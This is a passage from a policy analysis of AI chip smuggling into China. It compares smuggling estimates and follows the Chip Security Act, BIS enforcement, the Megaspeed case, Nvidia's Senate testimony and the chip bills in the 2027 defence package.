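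The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the chips each one sells. This is Grunewald and Fist's method, and Epoch took its ranges for 2024 largely from them. For 2025, Epoch widened the range for the number of sellers and allowed for much larger sellers during the months when the US had blocked the H20. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median of this estimate is 700,000.

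Epoch's figure of 660,000 can't be compared directly with the June report's 140,000, because it covers two years instead of one and measures computing power instead of the number of chips. Epoch also published a comparison by year, with 90 percent ranges, for which it reran the June report's model and got a median of 136,000.

| | Grunewald and Fist | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
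| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | no estimate | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | no estimate | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

For 2024, Epoch's count of chips is about a quarter higher, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. The gap in computing power is wider because Epoch assumes more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s. Most of the 660,000 comes from 2025. Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, each with about two and a half times the computing power of an H100.

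The agreement on 2024 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because half of Epoch's estimate uses the June report's assumptions and Grunewald and Fist both commented on a draft. The cases of diversion are better evidence because they come from a different part of the supply chain. The customs figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a series that added an item on Malaysia in September, are also better evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain without smuggling.

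If Epoch's median is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. The June report had estimated that they made up 10 percent of the training power China acquired in 2024. The first figure covers China's total and the second a single year's acquisitions, but a third is much harder to reconcile with the view that only a little smuggling gets past the controls. The controls may still work in the sense that China has far less computing power than it would otherwise buy. Epoch estimates that the smuggled chips account for about 3 percent of the world's total, roughly as much as the US company xAI had.

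None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies use abroad. The Select Committee cites a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was getting access to about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a cloud company. Renting chips this way is generally legal. By Epoch's conversion, 36,000 B200s are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, nearly as many as the June report's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024.

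According to Feith, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, it apparently also suspended the ban on selling Blackwells to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. BIS did not state that such sales need a licence until 31 May 2026. Better tracking would not have stopped these sales, because the chips were where their owners said they were.

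### Who cited the June report

Members of Congress and their witnesses now had several sources on smuggling, and the most prominent members and witnesses did not use Grunewald and Fist. On 16 April, the House Select Committee on China announced a long report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). None of the report's 72 notes cites Grunewald and Fist's June 2025 paper. Its section on smuggling relies on Justice Department press releases and news stories, and gives no estimate of the total smuggled. The notes do cite the Institute for Progress, Fist's employer, but only on how many chips Huawei can make.

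The committee's recommendations still overlap with the June report's. It asked Congress to pass the Chip Security Act and to give BIS and the Justice Department the staff they need. It also called for higher penalties and for chief executives to personally certify high-risk licence applications, but not for whistleblower rewards. Both the Chip Security Act and the budget request predate the June report, so the overlap is not evidence that the report influenced the committee.

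Feith testified to the Senate on 11 June 2026, exactly a year after Grunewald and Fist published their report. He cited Epoch's estimate, which used assumptions from that report, but he did not name Grunewald and Fist. He gave the estimate's full range, whereas the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had cited the 140,000 figure without its range.

### The Chip Security Act in committee

On 26 March, a week after the Super Micro indictment, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The Bloomberg Government article also describes the indictment as giving the bill new urgency.

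The bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced required location verification on exported chips, according to his office's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The committee's version instead requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show, as far as is practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The Commerce Department decides which mechanisms count, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. Commerce could therefore accept audits and require no location verification, although John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, praised the bill for "implementing location verification" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

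This is a retreat from Grunewald and Fist's proposal for regular proof from the chip itself, because audits depend on people. The broker in the Malaysian case was ready for Nvidia's inspectors, and prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants fooled auditors.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a critic with no legal training, argues that the bill should call for random audits instead of "periodic" ones. An owner who knows the date can arrange what the auditor will see. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the inspection numbers in the 2023 CNAS paper, which hold only if BIS picks the chips at random and the owner can't prepare.

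Audits have one political advantage over new firmware, which is that a foreign customer who fears a backdoor might accept an auditor's visit more readily. The change also came well before the Super Micro case. A draft amendment that the House Rules Committee received in July 2025 already listed periodic audits and certifications among the acceptable mechanisms.

The bill's reporting duty is closer to the original. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. Another clause allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. That record would cover more than the database Grunewald and Fist proposed, which left out small transfers. If Commerce chose audits and kept no record, BIS would know little more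 than it does now about where most chips are.

Rehman's post is mostly about the bill's deadlines. The May 2025 text gave Commerce 180 days to require security mechanisms and to set up the reporting duty, and the committee's version allows a year for each. The deadline for studying stronger mechanisms went from one year to two. After the study, Commerce has up to two more years to require them, but the bill now says it "may" do so rather than "shall". A law enacted in December 2026 might therefore bring in basic mechanisms in December 2027 and stronger ones at the end of 2030, if Commerce requires the stronger ones at all.

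At Epoch's rate for 2025, smugglers move about 140,000 chips in six months, as many as Grunewald and Fist estimated for the whole of 2024. The basic mechanisms would stop only some of these, but the extra half-year without them would still let more chips through. But Commerce has to write a rule that works for many kinds of data centre, and a bad rule written quickly could fail the same way audits did. This justifies the first year better than it justifies all four years.

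Rehman assumes that lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines, but offers no evidence. Huizenga did say the bill had benefited from "industry feedback" and the administration's technical advice. Cost is a weak objection to this version. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It does not count security requirements for licensed exports as a new mandate, because companies already need permission to export. It also expects the bill to bring in less than $500,000 in extra penalties over ten years, so fines would not cover the cost of the Chip Security Act, at least.

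The committee returned to export controls on 22 April. *Action Alert* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group that backed the whole package, lists fifteen bills on the agenda. One bill would give the government ten years to bring a case over an export violation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a 44 to 0 vote in favour. The extra time would help in cases like Super Micro's, where Epoch notes a long gap between BIS's hold on shipments to the front company and the indictment. It would also make tips about old shipments more valuable, and so increase the value of the whistleblower programme that Warner and Rounds proposed in April 2025. Neither the Select Committee nor Feith included that programme among the bills they urged Congress to pass.

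## Nvidia, the Commerce Department and the defence bill, July to December 2026

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that enforcing existing export controls took priority over writing new ones. That priority fits the June 2025 report's recommendations for more money and better intelligence, which would help BIS enforce the rules it already has. It fits the notification requirement less well because that would be a new rule, though one meant to help enforcement. BIS can't look for a missing chip if nobody has told it who bought the chip or where it should be.

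### Money, notifications and intelligence

Congress gave BIS more money, but much less than Grunewald and Fist had asked for. An agreed increase of 23 percent and a proposed increase of 123 percent both came up at the February 2026 hearing where David Peters confirmed the smuggling. A 23 percent increase raises the old budget of $191 million to about $235 million. The White House and the June report had called for $313 million, so BIS got a little over a third of the extra $122 million. The 123 percent figure can't describe the same request, which was for a 64 percent increase. It may refer to a later year or to enforcement alone.

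BIS does not seem to have adopted the notification requirement. In December 2026, Congress was still working on a bill to make the Commerce Department track exported chips, and Nvidia's chief executive told senators that the supply chain was too complicated for his company to follow. Grunewald and Fist thought BIS could introduce notifications under its existing powers and budget, so the smaller budget increase doesn't explain why it hasn't.

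It is harder to tell whether the intelligence agencies gave BIS more help, because they would keep most of it secret. CNAS was still proposing more intelligence support in September 2025, and there is no public evidence of a joint team of the kind Grunewald and Fist described. US officials now suspect an executive at Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the missing chips, of working with Chinese intelligence. So somebody was collecting information on people in the chip trade, but it may not have reached BIS in time to stop a shipment.

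CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* describes rising fines and a slowdown in government training and outreach for companies. Powers (2026) reports in *Mind the Gap* that by November the Commerce Department was stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. The fines give companies the incentive to check their customers that Grunewald and Fist thought was missing. But the June report also called for companies to share with BIS their plans for checking buyers, which is difficult if BIS talks to them less. A small distributor that wants to follow the rules may need the government's advice more than Nvidia does.

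### Investigations that stalled

On 3 December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies for stalled investigations into Nvidia chips sent to China. CBS reported that dozens of these investigations "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), and that frustrated investigators began passing cases to the FBI. CBS relied on four anonymous sources. Lutnick's spokesman called the allegations "completely false", according to International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026).

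The Megaspeed case is the most detailed example. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reprints part of a New York Times report on it. In late 2025, Commerce agents who had been investigating Megaspeed for months got an email from Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, asking about the inquiry. Teter wrote that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Some agents thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case. The case soon moved to the Justice Department.

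There may be an innocent explanation. Agents often talk to a company about a case that involves it, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed months earlier, so it had reason to want to know what the agents had found. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, which BIS can't, so the transfer did not necessarily help Megaspeed. But whatever Teter meant by the message, it used Kessler's name, and Kessler's subordinates could hardly ignore it.

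Members of both parties also complained. Senator Elizabeth Warren had demanded the administration's records on chip enforcement on 23 July, long before these stories, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). In December, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get round the controls. The department denies that too, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026).

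If the anonymous officials are right, enforcement stalled in the same year that, by Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers moved more chips than ever. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, and a bureau with about a dozen officers abroad would have missed a lot anyway. But it does make Grunewald and Fist's neglected June proposal to allow *qui tam* lawsuits look more useful, because these can go ahead even if the government doesn't take up the case. The report's other proposals mostly give BIS better information or more staff, so they depend on its leaders wanting to use them.

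### Chips that never enter China

BIS did write one important new rule, four months after Kessler's testimony. The rule is dated 16 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. As an interim final rule, it took effect before BIS had dealt with public comments, on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026).

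Chinese companies had been able to rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing any. ByteDance reportedly did so in Malaysia.

Location verification would not catch this kind of remote use. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip in a data centre nearby in Malaysia. The chip's signal arrives within a millisecond, so the chip must be less than 200 kilometres away, and it passes. An engineer in Beijing could still be using that chip over the internet to train a model. The check measures the distance between the chip and the server, so the user's location does not affect the result.

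The notification requirement would not help much either, because it covers the owner and the site of a chip but not the customers who rent it. The data centre's operator is in the best position to find out who those customers are and who owns them. Grunewald and Fist asked chip sellers to do the same due diligence, and it has the same weakness here. A Chinese company that can buy servers through a shell company can also rent them through one, and renting involves no shipment for customs officers to inspect. However, an operator that discovers the deception can cut the customer off within minutes, while smuggled chips keep working for years.

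The rule could have a large effect if operators follow it. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. The newspaper cited unnamed sources, and losing all access is the worst case.

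Supporters of the rule doubted that Lutnick would enforce it. The day after it took effect, an editorial in the conservative Washington Examiner, *Congress must hold Lutnick to the new China chip rule* (2026), described the rule as a set of controls he had resisted.

### Nvidia accepts that smuggling happens

Nvidia changed its public position late in 2026, after setbacks that autumn. In October, news outlets reported that US officials had found gaps in the company's checks on its customers. On 17 November, 15 experts signed a letter calling for a Justice Department investigation.

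MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had already privately told Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who backs the Chip Security Act, that it could implement the tracking the bill requires. Nvidia could therefore no longer argue that tracking was impossible, though it could still object that it would cost too much or scare off customers.

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He told the chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed computers "are being smuggled with our chips in it". It was the first time he had acknowledged this in public, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

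Huang acknowledged that Nvidia chips are smuggled, but said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled them and was still investigating. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Huang had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers don't send chips to China, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports. He said the smuggling happens later, after those customers have built the chips into computers and sold the computers to data centres. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's report in The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

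The June report gave a similar account of resale. Huang argued from this account that Nvidia is not to blame, while Grunewald and Fist argued that Nvidia should make its distributors check their buyers.

The Megaspeed case shows how far Nvidia's own checks went. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips. Nvidia's inspectors later visited Megaspeed's data centres, where servers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. Huang said Nvidia eventually "got the impression" that Megaspeed did not want the inspectors to see every box. Teter put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, the month Grunewald and Fist published their report.

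The inspections gave Nvidia a reason to stop selling, but they did so late. Reuters found that Megaspeed had contracts with Nvidia worth more than $13 billion, according to International Business Times, and Nvidia could not find all the chips that Megaspeed had imported.

The dates also make Huang's earlier denials look worse. When he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, he already knew the government was investigating a large customer. When Nvidia called smuggling through fake data centres "far-fetched" that December, it had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for six months. Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. He replied that "it was not a lie" because he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He may have meant what he said, since an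 investigation isn't proof, but in saying "no evidence" he made a stronger claim to investors than if he had said "no proof".

Nvidia maintains that it has complied with all US export control laws and never knowingly diverted a chip, and nobody has shown otherwise. Its sales to Megaspeed were legal when it made them, and a company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. In his opening statement, Huang said that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China. Because this statement is about what Nvidia believed, it can be true even if many chips reached China. He also said that Nvidia had created new posts for compliance and national security, and promised that it would share with the government what it learned about diversion.

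The Justice Department has supported Nvidia so far. When the company's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after a short absence, President Trump said the department had investigated and felt that Huang was "exonerated". Attorney General Todd Blanche made a narrower claim in an interview on 6 December, saying that the department had "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia and that Nvidia had helped it investigate other companies (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). But he said that if the department learned that anyone at Nvidia had committed a crime, "they will be charged" (Ma, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*, 2026).

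How much this clears Nvidia depends on how thoroughly the department has investigated. Huang told Warren he could not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about chip smuggling and that, as far as he knew, no law enforcement agency had asked him to keep or hand over records. This does not suggest the investigation is a sham, since investigators might well start with Megaspeed and get what they need from Nvidia's lawyers. But it is hard to see how the department could have exonerated Huang without interviewing him.

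On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the US to adopt software called Fleet Intelligence. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that the software can track processors for US government audits. It appears to be the location software that Nvidia was introducing as an option a year earlier.

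This requirement is close to what Grunewald and Fist wanted from the industry, and it came without a law. It would apply to companies like Megaspeed. A server in an unopened box can't report its position, but if the software is mandatory, thousands of chips that never report would stand out. The requirement would do less about the small sellers who account for most of the June report's estimate. A Malaysian shell company that buys a few hundred servers from a reseller is not a neocloud and may never deal with Nvidia.

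### Three bills in the defence package

Congress wanted more than Nvidia's promise, and in July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The NDAA sets US defence policy for the year. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers attach measures to it that might never get a vote on their own. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, and negotiators then had to agree on a common text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

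Only the Chip Security Act deals mainly with smuggling. According to Faisal's summary of the package, Commerce would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Warren, who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but if the final text keeps both options, Commerce could choose inventory monitoring and leave the chips untagged. The choice between them was a technical question when the House committee approved the bill in March, but by December it had become a question of whether to trust Commerce, whose own investigators accuse its leaders of blocking their cases.

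The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses such sales, so the immediate effect would be to prevent the administration from allowing them. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, such as the H200. Another part of the bill covers Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, which BIS's November rule also addresses. A future administration could withdraw that rule itself, but would need Congress to repeal a law.

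If the NDAA becomes law in December 2026, an 18-month ban would last until June 2028. The Chip Security Act's first security mechanisms would arrive in December 2027 under the House committee's timetable. They might then be in place for only about the last six months of the ban, though smugglers will presumably have the strongest motive for as long as it lasts.

The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips, such as those of ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Huawei's suppliers need those machines, so the bill, though not about smuggling, is relevant to the argument that Huawei will soon replace Nvidia in China anyway. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with US permission, instead of being banned outright from doing so.

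Opponents wanted Congress to pass the NDAA without these measures. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues that Congress can protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains. This concern is strongest for the MATCH Act, because allied governments would have to cooperate and ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. For Nvidia, the immediate cost looks small. It sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips in China last quarter, but it has stopped selling H200s there and tells investors to expect no revenue from the country. Nvidia also cannot easily argue that tracking will drive foreign customers to Huawei, because it has just made tracking compulsory for many of them.

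The better argument against the Overwatch Act is still that Chinese developers depend on American chips, and if they can't buy them, they will help Huawei improve its own. An 18-month ban would test that argument, but if the argument is right, the ban would strengthen Huawei.

The year before, Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied Congress to drop a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defence bill. At the December hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

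Scott's position had been the main uncertainty in the Senate, because his committee oversees export controls. On 3 December, he signalled support for the bills for the first time, according to Politico's report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that he gave it shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Huang's testimony therefore can't have persuaded him, though the weeks of news about Megaspeed may have. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026) reported that lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval.

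That weekend, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the measures. He said over 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the best chips to China, but the survey he cited is a little less clear, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). It found that 57 percent supported strict limits on such sales and 36 percent opposed them, while 64 percent prioritized denying China a military advantage over letting American firms sell abroad.

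Congress had not passed the package as of 7 December. Scott said that day that the three bills could accompany the next legislation to become law, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). His committee expected to question Lutnick on 17 December and had authorised a subpoena in case he didn't come.
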